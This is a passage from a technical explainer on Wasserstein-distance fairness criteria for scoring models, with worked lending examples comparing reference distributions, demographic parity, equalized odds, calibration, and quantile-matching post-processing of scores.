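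The choice between the pooled distribution and the W1 barycenter made only a modest difference in most of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which moved models' scores onto each in turn on four datasets. The pooled version had a lower average error across thresholds on three of the four, but left slightly more pairwise disparity on most of them. The largest difference was on a dataset of crime rates in US communities, where the pooled version left a disparity of 0.822 and the barycenter version 0.680. Moving scores onto the barycenter changes the fewest decisions, but some of the decisions it preserves are mistakes, so it does not necessarily give the lowest error.

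### What population weights do

Under these formulas, a small group's gap has little effect on the criterion. Suppose a group makes up 1% of applicants and scores 0.5 lower than everyone else at every rank. Averaged over all thresholds, its approval rate is 50 percentage points lower, but the criterion is only 0.0099 with the pooled reference and 0.005 with the W1 barycenter. With either reference, the criterion would be 0.01 for two groups of equal size whose scores differ by 0.02 at every rank.

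With the W1 barycenter, 0.005 is the expected share of all decisions that would have to change for the groups to match, or one in two hundred. An institution can sensibly use this number to judge how much disruption fairness would cause, but it can learn almost nothing from it about how differently the model treats the small group.

Population weights also make the total depend on each group's share of applicants. If B grew from 25% to 50% of applicants and neither group's score distribution changed, the lender's total would rise from 0.05625 to 0.075 with the pooled reference and from 0.0375 to 0.075 with the W1 barycenter. An auditor comparing two years should keep the shares fixed, or the comparison will mix changes in the model with changes in the population.

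An alternative is to weight all groups equally, as a metric for text written by language models does. With two groups, the average distance is then $W/2$ for the pooled distribution and for either barycenter, whatever the groups' population shares. The 1% group's gap of 0.5 gives 0.25, compared with 0.0099 under population weights. But the equal-weight average depends on how the auditor draws the groups. If the lender split A into two halves with identical score distributions, the equal-weight average distance from the pooled distribution would fall from 0.075 to 0.0625. The population-weighted average would stay the same, because the two halves together would count as much as A did.

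Weights are used both to choose the reference and to add up the distances, and the two sets of weights can differ. Chzhen and Schreuder treat the weights as a free choice and compare three options for a W2 barycenter. Weights proportional to population share put the reference closer to the majority's distribution, inverse weights put it closer to the minority's, and equal weights put it halfway between them. The lender's median scores are 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B, so the barycenter's median would be 0.475 with proportional weights, 0.425 with inverse weights and 0.45 with equal weights. In data repair, del Barrio and colleagues weighted the barycenter by population share, while *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) used equal weights.

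Another approach is to drop the sum and look only at the group furthest from the reference. For the lender with the pooled reference, that is B, at 0.1125. For the 1% group it is 0.495, nearly the full gap. This follows from a general property of the pooled distribution, which holds for any number of groups:

$$W_1(P_a, P_{\text{pool}}) = (1 - p_a)\, W_1(P_a, P_{\text{everyone else}})$$

A small group contributes little to the pooled distribution, so its distance to that distribution is almost its distance to the rest of the population. In Xiong and colleagues' method, the ratio of each group's rate to the target rate must stay within a set tolerance of 1 for every outcome, however small the group is.

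The reference can also be chosen with the worst-off group in mind. In *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2024) look for a barycenter that is about equally far from all the distributions. They work with data such as 3D shapes and image colours rather than people's scores, but the problem is the same. Equal weights do not ensure this. Suppose everyone scores 0 in one group and 1 in each of two others. The equal-weight W1 barycenter is at 1, at distances of 1, 0 and 0 from the three groups. Exactly equal distances may be impossible in general, so one of their solutions minimizes the largest distance. In this example, that puts the reference at 0.5, which is 0.5 from every group.

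The worst-group distance does not reflect improvements in any other group, and if the worst group is small, it can be mostly sampling noise. Neither the worst-group distance nor the total is enough alone, so an auditor should report the total together with each group's distance and share.

### From the reference to pairs of groups

The triangle inequality connects pairwise disparity to distances from a reference, because the distance between two groups is never more than the distance of going through $R$:

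$$W_1(P_a, P_b) \le W_1(P_a, R) + W_1(P_b, R)$$

With $K$ groups, each group belongs to $K-1$ pairs. Adding up the inequality over all pairs gives

$$\sum_{a<b} W_1(P_a, P_b) \le (K-1) \sum_a W_1(P_a, R)$$

Jiang and colleagues' version has $2(K-1)$ on the right because their formula counts each pair in both orders, but their results seem to count each pair once. For two groups, the unweighted distances to the pooled distribution add up to exactly $W$, the distance between the groups. On the German credit data, split into two age groups, they report 0.102 for that sum and 0.103 for pairwise disparity. Counting both orders would have given a pairwise disparity of about 0.204.

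The right-hand side is an unweighted sum. The weighted criterion $D$ gives a weaker guarantee:

$$W_1(P_a, P_b) \le \frac{D}{\min(p_a, p_b)}$$

For the lender with the pooled reference, this gives an upper limit of 0.225 on the distance between the groups, which is actually 0.15. If one group has a 1% share, even a total of 0.01 allows a distance of 1, the largest possible. Chzhen and Schreuder get the same factor, one over the smallest weight, when they use their weighted W2 measure to bound an unweighted sum of Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances.

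A pairwise measure that also uses population weights stays much closer to $D$. Draw two people at random and take the W1 distance between their groups, which is zero if they belong to the same one. The expected value is

$$G = \sum_a \sum_b p_a p_b \, W_1(P_a, P_b)$$

Averaging the triangle inequality over both draws gives $G \le 2D$ for any reference. For the pooled distribution and both barycenters, $D \le G$ also holds, because a group's distance to the average of several distributions is at most its average distance to them, and the W1 barycenter gives a $D$ no larger than the pooled distribution does. $D$ therefore lies between $G/2$ and $G$ for these three references, so switching among them can at most double $D$. There is no such limit for a small group's distribution or an outside reference. In the three-group example, $G$ is 0.12, so the pooled distribution and both barycenters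 each give a $D$ between 0.06 and 0.12.

Wang and colleagues use the triangle inequality in the other direction. They want every pair of groups to be within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of each other, and keeping every group within $\epsilon/2$ of a fixed barycenter ensures this. That condition is stricter than necessary. The lender's groups are 0.15 apart and so meet a pairwise limit of 0.15, but B is 0.1125 from the W2 barycenter, which is more than the 0.075 the condition allows.

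### A claim about the tightest bound

The barycenter used by Jiang and colleagues minimizes the sum of distances weighted by population share, but their bound on pairwise disparity uses the unweighted sum. Their barycenter therefore does not, in general, give the tightest bound of any reference, although they say it does "by the definition of the barycenter".

Three groups are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the groups make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the population, and everyone scores 0 in the first group and 1 in the other two. The weighted W1 barycenter is at 0 because the first group has a majority.

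| Reference | Weighted sum | Unweighted sum | Bound on pairwise disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores at 0 (weighted barycenter) | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| All scores at 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |

The true pairwise disparity, counting each pair once, is 2. The reference at 1 gives a bound of exactly 2, while the weighted barycenter gives a bound of 4. The claim does hold when all groups have equal shares, and it holds for any two groups. With two groups, the unweighted sum equals $W$ when the reference is either group's distribution, and no other reference makes it smaller.

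Chiappa and colleagues repeat the claim for squared W2 distances, where it can fail even with two groups. If everyone in one group scores 0 and everyone in the other scores 1, with shares of 75% and 25%, the weighted W2 barycenter is at 0.25. The unweighted sum of squared distances is 0.625 there but 0.5 at the midpoint.

The mistake doesn't affect Jiang and colleagues' reason for moving scores to the weighted W1 barycenter, because that calculation uses population weights throughout. Their bound is also still valid, but it would be tightest with the equal-weight barycenter.

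## How the criterion differs from demographic parity and equal error rates

If there are two groups of given sizes and the reference is the pooled distribution or a barycenter, the weighted distance to the reference is a fixed multiple of the W1 distance between the groups. Most comparisons with other criteria can therefore use the distance between the groups alone.

### Demographic parity

Suppose a model outputs only decisions, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and approves 60% of one group and 45% of another. To make the distributions match, 15% of the second group must move a distance of 1, from 0 to 1, so W1 is 0.15, the same as the gap in approval rates. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, prove an equivalence of this kind for every Wasserstein distance, though for W2 the squared distance equals the gap. W1 therefore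 measures the same gap as demographic parity when outputs are yes-or-no. With the pooled reference, the weighted criterion is the average, over people, of the gap between their group's approval rate and the overall rate.

When applied to scores, the criterion is stricter than demographic parity at a single threshold. The lender satisfies demographic parity at its threshold of 0.5, yet W1 between its groups is 0.15. A small positive W1 does not guarantee parity at any particular threshold, including the one in use, but it limits how common large gaps can be. Since W1 is the average gap in approval rates across thresholds, gaps of size $g$ or more can cover at most a share $W_1/g$ of the scale. For the lender, gaps of 0.25 or more can cover at most 60% of the scale, and they cover exactly that much.

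### Equal error rates

Equalized odds depends on true outcomes and W1 does not, so each can hold while the other fails.

A perfect predictor gives a score of 1 to everyone who would repay and 0 to everyone else. It satisfies equalized odds because the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group. But if the base rate, the share of people who would repay, is 60% in one group and 40% in the other, those same shares score 1, and the W1 distance between the two groups' score distributions is 0.2.

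Now take two groups with the same four scores, each equally common, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Score | Decision | Outcome in group 1 | Outcome in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Refuse | Default | Repay |
| 0.4 | Refuse | Default | Default |
| 0.6 | Approve | Repay | Repay |
| 0.8 | Approve | Repay | Default |

The two groups' score distributions are identical, so W1 is zero. In group 1, the lender approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default. In group 2, it approves half of those who would repay and half of those who would default, which is no better than tossing a coin. Half of each group would repay, so the gap in error rates is not caused by a difference in base rates.

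Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, warn that a measure of gaps in outputs can miss differences in error rates. Their example is a model that approves half of each group but gets every decision right in one group and wrong in the other.

A firm can satisfy demographic parity through neglect or in bad faith. *Fairness Through Awareness* mentions firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the best ones. A firm could also deliberately choose unqualified candidates and later use their failure to justify discrimination. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes demographic parity as particularly easy to game in this way, and W1 has the same weakness.

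Both criteria can hold at once, but only in special cases. Write $b_a$ for the base rate of group $a$, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. If these two rates are the same in every group, the positive rate in group $a$ is

$$\text{TPR}\, b_a + \text{FPR}\,(1 - b_a) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\, b_a$$

The groups' positive rates therefore differ by $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(b_A - b_B)$. This difference is zero only if the base rates $b_A$ and $b_B$ are equal or if the decisions are independent of the outcome ($\text{TPR} = \text{FPR}$).

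*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same result and illustrates it with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, but only a tenth of the 2,000 young workers would. The bank can meet both demographic parity and equalized odds if, in each group, it preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. If it preselected 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, it would satisfy equalized odds but not demographic parity, because it would preselect 33% of experienced workers and 17% of young ones. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before relying on demographic parity, which many legal frameworks use because it needs no outcome data.

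The same algebra works for whole distributions. Suppose a score satisfies equalized odds at every threshold. People with a positive outcome then have the same score distribution in every group, $P_{\text{pos}}$, and people with a negative outcome have the same distribution, $P_{\text{neg}}$. Each group is a mixture of the two in proportion to its base rate, so

$$W_1(P_A, P_B) = |b_A - b_B| \; W_1(P_{\text{pos}}, P_{\text{neg}})$$

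The last factor measures how far apart the scores are for people who would repay and people who would default, and it equals 1 for the perfect predictor. So among scores that satisfy equalized odds, the ones that separate outcomes best are furthest from strong demographic parity.

### Calibration

Han and colleagues' result that W1 is never smaller than the gap in mean scores has a short proof. A group's mean score is the average of its quantile function over all ranks, and the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values:

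$$|\bar S_A - \bar S_B| = \left| \int_0^1 (Q_A - Q_B)\, dv \right| \le \int_0^1 |Q_A - Q_B|\, dv = W_1(P_A, P_B)$$

Calibration within groups fixes those means. If a share $s$ of the members with score $s$ have the positive outcome, then averaging over all the scores in a group gives its base rate. For calibrated scores, therefore,

$$W_1(P_A, P_B) \ge |b_A - b_B|$$

When base rates differ, calibrated scores cannot have a W1 distance of zero to the shared reference in every group. For any two groups, the distances must sum to at least the difference between their base rates. Some calibrated scores attain this bound. For example, a lender could give all applicants their group's base rate as a score and use a reference distribution that lies between the two rates.

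The lender's mean scores are 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B. If its scores are calibrated within groups, these are also the repayment rates, and its W1 of 0.15 is the lowest any calibrated score could have. To reduce it further, the lender would have to overstate B's chances of repaying, understate A's, or both. The weighted criterion has a similar lower bound, $D \ge \sum_a p_a |b_a - m|$, where $m$ is the mean of the reference distribution. When the reference is the W1 barycenter, the lender's bound is 0.0375, which equals its $D$.

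Together, the results for equalized odds and calibration prove a conflict like the one Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found. Calibration requires W1 to be at least the gap in base rates. Equalized odds at every threshold makes W1 equal to that gap times $W_1(P_{\text{pos}}, P_{\text{neg}})$, which is at most 1 for scores between 0 and 1. If base rates differ, both can hold only when this factor is 1, which for calibrated scores means perfect prediction.

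The looser definition of calibration requires only that groups have equal outcome rates at each score. It also rules out a W1 of zero when base rates differ, because identical score distributions would then imply identical base rates. But a lender can make W1 as small as it likes by rescaling its scores without reordering them, which preserves this kind of calibration.

Yeom and Tschantz also object to calibration as a fairness test because a threshold can turn a small difference in calibrated scores into a large difference in decisions. If everyone in one group has an accurate score of 0.51 and everyone in another has one of 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

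### The dispute over base rates

A lender could in principle satisfy all of these criteria if base rates were equal across groups. When base rates differ, the lender has to choose among the criteria, and people disagree about what the difference in base rates means.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace the disagreement to assumptions about the quality a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's ability, which can't be observed directly and is measured by stand-ins such as test scores. One worldview, "what you see is what you get", assumes that the measurements are accurate. The other, "we're all equal", assumes that groups barely differ in the underlying quality. They express the second assumption as a small limit on the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups, and define group fairness as the same kind of limit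 on a model's outputs. In their framework, requiring similar score distributions guarantees non-discrimination if the groups are similar in the underlying quality.

The argument for equal distributions is strongest when the outcome data are biased. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime. A model that predicted re-arrest perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and calibration while reproducing the bias in policing. Neither criterion can reveal this bias, because both are calculated as if the arrest record were accurate.

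Yeom and Tschantz define disparity amplification as a gap between groups in a model's positive rates that is larger than the gap in the underlying quality. Demographic parity always prevents it. Equalized odds prevents it if the recorded outcomes are accurate, but may not if they are biased.

A real gap can also be unjust. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish people's innate potential from their abilities at the time of measurement. Two groups with the same potential can develop different abilities because of their schools or their parents' income and connections. The paper calls this "life's bias", as opposed to measurement bias. Someone who considers such a gap unjust may want scores to disregard it even if every measurement is accurate. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) makes the related point that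 current base rates may be a poor guide to classification when historical mistreatment explains them.

Some differences between groups are real and matter to the decision. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of predicting physical strength, where demographic parity between men and women could make a model useless. Friedler and colleagues point out that if one group performs better at the task, equalizing outputs discriminates against it, because its members receive worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group. Equalizing outputs can also harm the people it is meant to help. Someone who gets a loan because the lender overstated their chance of repaying may default and damage their credit record.

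After finding counterexamples, Hertweck and colleagues reject a compromise that would require equal distributions if, and only if, the gap between groups comes from injustice or measurement error. This rule could fail if, for instance, undeserved poverty gives one group a higher rate of heart disease and a clinic uses risk scores to decide whom to treat. The gap is unjust, but equalizing the scores would deny treatment to some of the people who need it. The rule can also fail by permitting a gap that comes from neither source, since an institution may still want a group to be adequately represented. Yeom and Tschantz say this goal cannot be expressed in terms of individuals' qualities.

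The case for a W1 near zero is fairly good for interview invitations based on doubtful performance ratings, since an undeserved interview does little harm. It is much weaker when the outcome data are reliable and an inaccurate score can hurt the person who receives it.

Most real cases probably fall between the two worldviews. Yeom and Tschantz therefore suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the recorded gap is real, and let a model's gap in positive rates be up to $\alpha$ times the gap in recorded outcomes. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, positive rates could differ by up to 0.1. Requiring full parity in that situation would cap accuracy, averaged over the two groups, at 95%. Setting $\alpha$ too high would allow unjustified disparity. Yeom and Tschantz leave the choice of $\alpha$ to social research and public dialogue. That seems right, but it means that the test cannot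 resolve disagreement about how much of the gap is real.

### Comparing people who are alike in some respect

Another response is to compare people across groups only when they share a characteristic that could justify their scores. The distance is defined the same way but applied to these narrower sets of people.

*Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* compares the scores of people with the same true outcome. This gives two W1 distances, one for each outcome, as in Becker and colleagues' test on the Adult dataset. These distances equal the average gaps in true and false positive rates across thresholds. If both are zero, equalized odds holds at every threshold.

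This reverses the results for the two constructed cases. The perfect predictor now has distances of zero. In the case with identical score distributions, the people who would repay score 0.6 and 0.8 in group 1 but 0.2 and 0.6 in group 2, so the distance between the groups is 0.3. The distance for people who would default is also 0.3.

The paper's method for reducing these distances would not help in the second case. It moves each group's scores some or all of the way towards a common distribution and stops where the gap in error rates is smallest. Here the groups already share a distribution, so no scores move and both distances stay at 0.3. Comparing people by outcome also loses the main advantage of W1, which is that it needs no outcome data, so bias in that data cannot affect it.

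In *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) compare people who have the same value of a feature that the institution may legitimately use, such as income. They use a hypothetical loan process to show why this matters.

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
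| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The overall approval rates are equal, so W1 between the decisions for men and women is zero. Within every income level, though, women's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower, so W1 there is 0.2. If the lender instead approved 70%, 50% and 30% of applicants at the three levels regardless of sex, the gaps within levels would disappear, but it would approve 60% of women and 40% of men overall.

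To combine the distances at different income levels into one number, Ghassemi and colleagues consider weighting the levels equally, by their share of the population, or by the average of their shares within the two groups. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose men made up 90% of applicants and the only gap was 0.3 among high earners. The combined distance would be 0.1 with equal weights and 0.105 with averaged shares, but only 0.045 with population shares, because high incomes are more common among women, who would make up only 10% of applicants. Ghassemi and colleagues also define a nested Wasserstein measure that puts an infinite penalty on moving people between levels. This measure is infinite whenever the groups have different income distributions, as they do in this table, so a weighted average is more useful for an audit.

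The larger difficulty is deciding which features an auditor can legitimately condition on. If the auditor conditioned on every input to a model that does not use group membership, W1 would always be zero, because people with identical inputs get identical scores. Even income is debatable, since income differences may result from discrimination.

Chiappa and colleagues examine how group membership affects the score and require equality only along the causal paths they consider unfair. In their college admissions example, women apply more often to departments with low admission rates. They suggest that admitting fewer women could be fair if it results from where women apply, but not if the college treats a woman worse than an equally qualified man applying to the same department.

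To test this, an auditor can keep women's actual qualifications and departments and have the model score them twice, once as women and once as men. The criterion requires the two score distributions to match. If the model adds 0.1 to the score of anyone recorded as a man, W1 between the distributions is 0.1, whatever the differences between departments. A stricter version requires each woman's own score to stay the same, which rules out individual changes that cancel out across the group. Both versions need a causal model, and someone must decide which paths are fair. A critic could reasonably dispute treating the path through department as fair by asking why women apply to those departments.

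Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, link the causal approach with conditioning. In their example, a model that predicts students' grades is counterfactually fair if changing a student's group while holding ability fixed leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring identical score distributions across groups at each level of ability. To measure violations, they compute the weighted sum of squared W2 distances to the barycenter at each level of ability, then average over ability. The weighted distance to the reference is a similar sum for whole groups.

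The causal model assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group and can be determined from the available features and group membership. Under the first assumption, if groups have equal scores at each ability level, they also have equal score distributions overall. Counterfactual fairness is therefore stricter than strong demographic parity here, and anyone who rejects the "we're all equal" assumption would also reject the model. In the loan example, income is distributed differently among men and women, so neither condition implies the other.

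### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues formalize individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, with a distance $d(x, y)$ that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If $M(x)$ is the probability that person $x$ gets a positive decision, they require

$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x, y)$$

"Fairness Through Awareness" considers models in which any two people's chances of approval differ by at most the distance $d$ between them. It proves that the largest gap in positive rates such a model can produce between two groups is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups, measured with $d$, provided that $d$ is never more than 1. Here optimal transport pairs people instead of scores, choosing the pairing between the groups with the smallest average $d$. The gap cannot be larger than this average because the chances of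 approval within each pair differ by at most $d$.

For the lender, suppose $d$ is the difference between two applicants' original scores. The groups are then 0.15 apart, so an individually fair rule can produce a gap in approval rates of at most 0.15. Approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score gives exactly that gap, with rates of 60% and 45%. A threshold of 0.8 gives a larger gap of 0.25. It can exceed the limit because it is not individually fair in this sense, since two applicants with scores just either side of it get opposite decisions.

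When groups are far apart, individual fairness no longer guarantees anything close to parity. Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring parity anyway, keeping the similarity condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. Some relaxation seems hard to avoid. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves, under two assumptions, that the predictor with the lowest squared error among those satisfying strong demographic parity violates individual fairness, even if the limit is any fixed multiple of $d$. One assumption is that the original predictions do not already satisfy parity. For example, if the lender moves everyone to the W2 barycenter score at their within-group rank, two applicants who both scored 0.7 get different scores, 0.675 for the one in A and 0.85 for the one in B.

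Whether that is unfair depends on whether the two applicants were really alike. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the real disagreement is between worldviews, since someone who thinks one group faces greater obstacles can build that belief into the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues describe one such measure, which treats the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group. By that measure, the A applicant who scores 0.7 is most like the B applicant who scores 0.6, because each holds the same rank within their group, and both move to 0.675.

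## Moving each group's scores onto the reference after training

An institution can use quantile matching to give every group the same score distribution without retraining its model. The method finds each person's percentile within their group and replaces their score with the reference score at that percentile. It requires a sample of scores with group labels, but no outcome data.

### Quantile matching

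For a person in group $a$, the procedure has four steps.

1. The model produces a score, $s$.
2. The institution finds the person's rank within the group, $F_a(s)$, which is the share of the group scoring at or below $s$.
3. It looks up the reference score at that rank, $Q_R(F_a(s))$, which becomes the person's new score.
4. It compares the new score with a threshold that is the same for everyone.

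Suppose the lender uses the W1 barycenter as its reference. For its two groups, the barycenter is group A's distribution, so A's scores stay the same and only B's scores move.

| Old score in B | Rank within B | New score | Thresholds at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.3 | 0.1 to just below 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 to just below 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 0.7 | 0.6 to just below 0.7 |
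| 0.7 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.7 to just below 0.9 |

The order within each group stays the same, so the lender could reach the same decisions by keeping the old scores and setting a separate threshold for each group. Either way, the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides, which the law may not allow.

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified version. They sort each group by score, divide it into 100 bins of equal size, and do the same with the barycenter. Everyone in a group's 37th bin, for example, then gets the same score, taken from the barycenter's 37th bin. They describe this as the highest score in that bin, but their formula gives the lowest. The two are only about one percentile apart. This approximation cut pairwise disparity on the Adult dataset from 0.806 to 0.042.

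### Why the W1 barycenter changes the fewest decisions

Suppose a rule $T$ moves every group's scores onto some common distribution $R$, and the threshold is uniform between 0 and 1. Since the chance that a decision changes equals the distance the score moves, the expected share of decisions that change in the whole population is

$$\sum_a p_a \, \mathbb{E}\,|S_a - T_a(S_a)| \;\ge\; \sum_a p_a W_1(P_a, R) \;\ge\; \sum_a p_a W_1(P_a, R^*)$$

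where $R^*$ is the W1 barycenter. The first inequality follows from the definition of W1, and quantile matching makes it an equality. The second follows from the definition of the barycenter. Jiang and colleagues conclude that matching ranks to the W1 barycenter changes the fewest decisions on average.

Group B's scores move by 0.15 on average, and B makes up a quarter of the lender's applicants, so the lender should expect to change 3.75% of its decisions, or 0.6 decisions among its sixteen applicants, all in group B. Every change is a new approval because no score in B falls.

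The result does not depend on a uniform threshold. For any threshold, let $r_a$ be group $a$'s approval rate, and suppose that all groups must end up with a common rate $r$. At least a share $|r_a - r|$ of group $a$'s decisions must change, so the share of all decisions that change is at least $\sum_a p_a |r_a - r|$. This sum is smallest when $r$ is the weighted median of the groups' rates, which is the rate that the W1 barycenter gives at every threshold. Quantile matching changes exactly the share $|r_a - r|$ in each group. At a threshold of 0.8, the lender can reach parity by approving the top quarter of B, which changes 6.25% of all decisions, or by refusing the top quarter of A, which changes 18.75%. Quantile matching approves the top quarter of B.

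So an institution that wants to change its current decisions as little as possible has a strong reason to use the W1 barycenter, whatever threshold it later chooses, but one that cares more about accuracy needs a different target.

### The best predictions under squared error

Let $f(x,a)$ be the best possible prediction for a person with features $x$ in group $a$, meaning the average outcome among all such people. For any other predictor $g$ that uses the same information, the squared error splits in two:

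$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}(Y-f)^2 + \mathbb{E}(f-g)^2$$

The first term is unavoidable. The second is the added risk, and the problem is to minimize it while giving all groups the same distribution of predictions.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* solved this problem independently in 2020. If each group's predictions have a density, the best predictor with identical distributions is

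$$g^*(x,a) = \sum_b p_b \, Q_b\big(F_a(f(x,a))\big)$$

and its added risk is

$$\mathbb{E}(f-g^*)^2 = \sum_a p_a \, W_2^2(P_a, R_{W2})$$

where $R_{W2}$ is the W2 barycenter. In other words, the best method is quantile matching with the W2 barycenter as the reference.

The proof resembles the one for changed decisions. A predictor $g$ that gives every group the output distribution $R$ pairs each person's old prediction with a new one, so it defines a transport plan from each $P_a$ to $R$. Its average squared change in group $a$ is therefore at least $W_2^2(P_a, R)$, and matching ranks attains this minimum. The best $R$ minimizes the weighted sum of $W_2^2(P_a, R)$ over the groups, which is the definition of the W2 barycenter.

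For the lender, the calculation is as follows.

| Quarter of the group | A's old score | B's old score | New score for both | Squared move in A | Squared move in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.000625 | 0.005625 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.000625 | 0.005625 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5625 | 0.0015625 | 0.0140625 |

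The added risk is $0.75 \times 0.0015625 + 0.25 \times 0.0140625 = 0.0046875$. If the old scores were accurate probabilities, this raises the lender's squared error by about 2.5% from 0.19125. Group B has a quarter of the applicants but accounts for three quarters of the added risk, because its scores move further.

Moving everyone's scores to the W1 barycenter instead would add 0.00625 to the squared error, but it would change fewer decisions, an expected 3.75% compared with 5.625% for the W2 barycenter.

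*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* explains the formula with salaries. Two candidates who hold the same rank in their respective groups should both receive the average of their two market salaries, weighted by group size. The pair's total pay rises if the larger group earns more at that rank. With the lender's numbers, the top applicants in A and B go from 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.85 each, so their total rises from 1.6 to 1.7. The employer's budget stays the same because A has three members for every one in B, and their three losses of 0.05 cancel B's gain of 0.15.

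The theorem in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* is more general in that it gives the increase in mean squared error from any requirement that depends only on the groups' distributions of predictions, such as a limit on how much the groups' mean predictions vary. The increase is the smallest weighted sum of squared W2 distances from the groups' original distributions to any set of distributions that meets the requirement. A lender that only partly matches the groups' distributions can therefore calculate the increase in the same way.

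### Estimating ranks from a sample

In practice, nobody knows the groups' true distributions, and many models give large numbers of people the same score. These ties can cause large errors in quantile matching. For example, everyone in group C scores 0.6, so they all have a rank of 100%. If the reference is A's distribution, the formula gives all of them A's top score, 0.9.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* breaks such ties at random by adding a tiny random number to every score, for example one between −0.00001 and 0.00001, which hardly affects accuracy. Members of C would then spread evenly over the ranks, and about a quarter of them would receive each of A's four scores. The distributions match, but only because members of C are picked at random to get 0.9 or 0.3. If a model cannot distinguish between people in a group, randomizing is the only way to match their scores to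 a spread-out reference.

The method also splits each group's sample into two halves. It uses one half to find a new person's rank and the other to supply the score at each rank. A new person is equally likely to rank anywhere among the first half, whatever the group's score distribution. The scores at each rank don't affect this because they come from different people. Outcomes aren't needed for either half, so a lender can use applicants whose repayment it never observed.

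The resulting guarantee holds for any base model and any population. Let $N$ be the size of the smaller of the two groups' samples. Averaged over the samples the institution might have drawn, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two groups' new scores is at most $2/(N+2)$, and it is zero if the samples are the same size. With 1,000 people in the smaller sample, the limit is about 0.002.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because an institution draws only one sample and has to live with its errors. A second result covers this case. The expected distance, given the sample actually drawn, is at most

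$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}}$$

which is 0.19 for 1,000 people. To bring it down to 0.05, the institution would need about 14,400 people in its smaller group. This is an upper limit and actual distances are often much smaller, but small groups get little protection from it.

The guarantee does not cover accuracy, since the method would also equalize the scores of a useless model. Accurate predictions require a base model close to the best predictor. With such a model, and if the density of predictions in each group is bounded above and away from zero, the new predictions approach the best fair ones as the samples grow.

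### Accuracy lost in experiments

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* tests the method on five datasets with three kinds of base model, repeating each test on 30 random splits of the data. The table shows the results for random forests, which combine many decision trees. KS is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups.

| What the model predicts | Groups | Squared error before | After | KS before | After |
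|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | Share of Black residents, high or low | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | White, non-white | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Grades in a US youth survey | Race | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' final grades | Gender | 3.59 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| First-semester university grades | Gender | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

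The distances fall to 0.08 or less everywhere, while the error rises by between 14% and 65%. The largest increase is on the crime data, where the average crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.35 in one group and 0.13 in the other. The theorem makes a large increase unavoidable here, because squared W2 is never less than the squared gap between means. With two groups of nearly equal size, the added risk is therefore at least a quarter of $0.22^2$, or about 0.012. The random forest's error rose by 0.013. The errors of the linear and kernel models rose by only 0.008 and 0.010, which is consistent with the theorem because it bounds the added risk relative to the best possible predictor, and these models started with larger errors.

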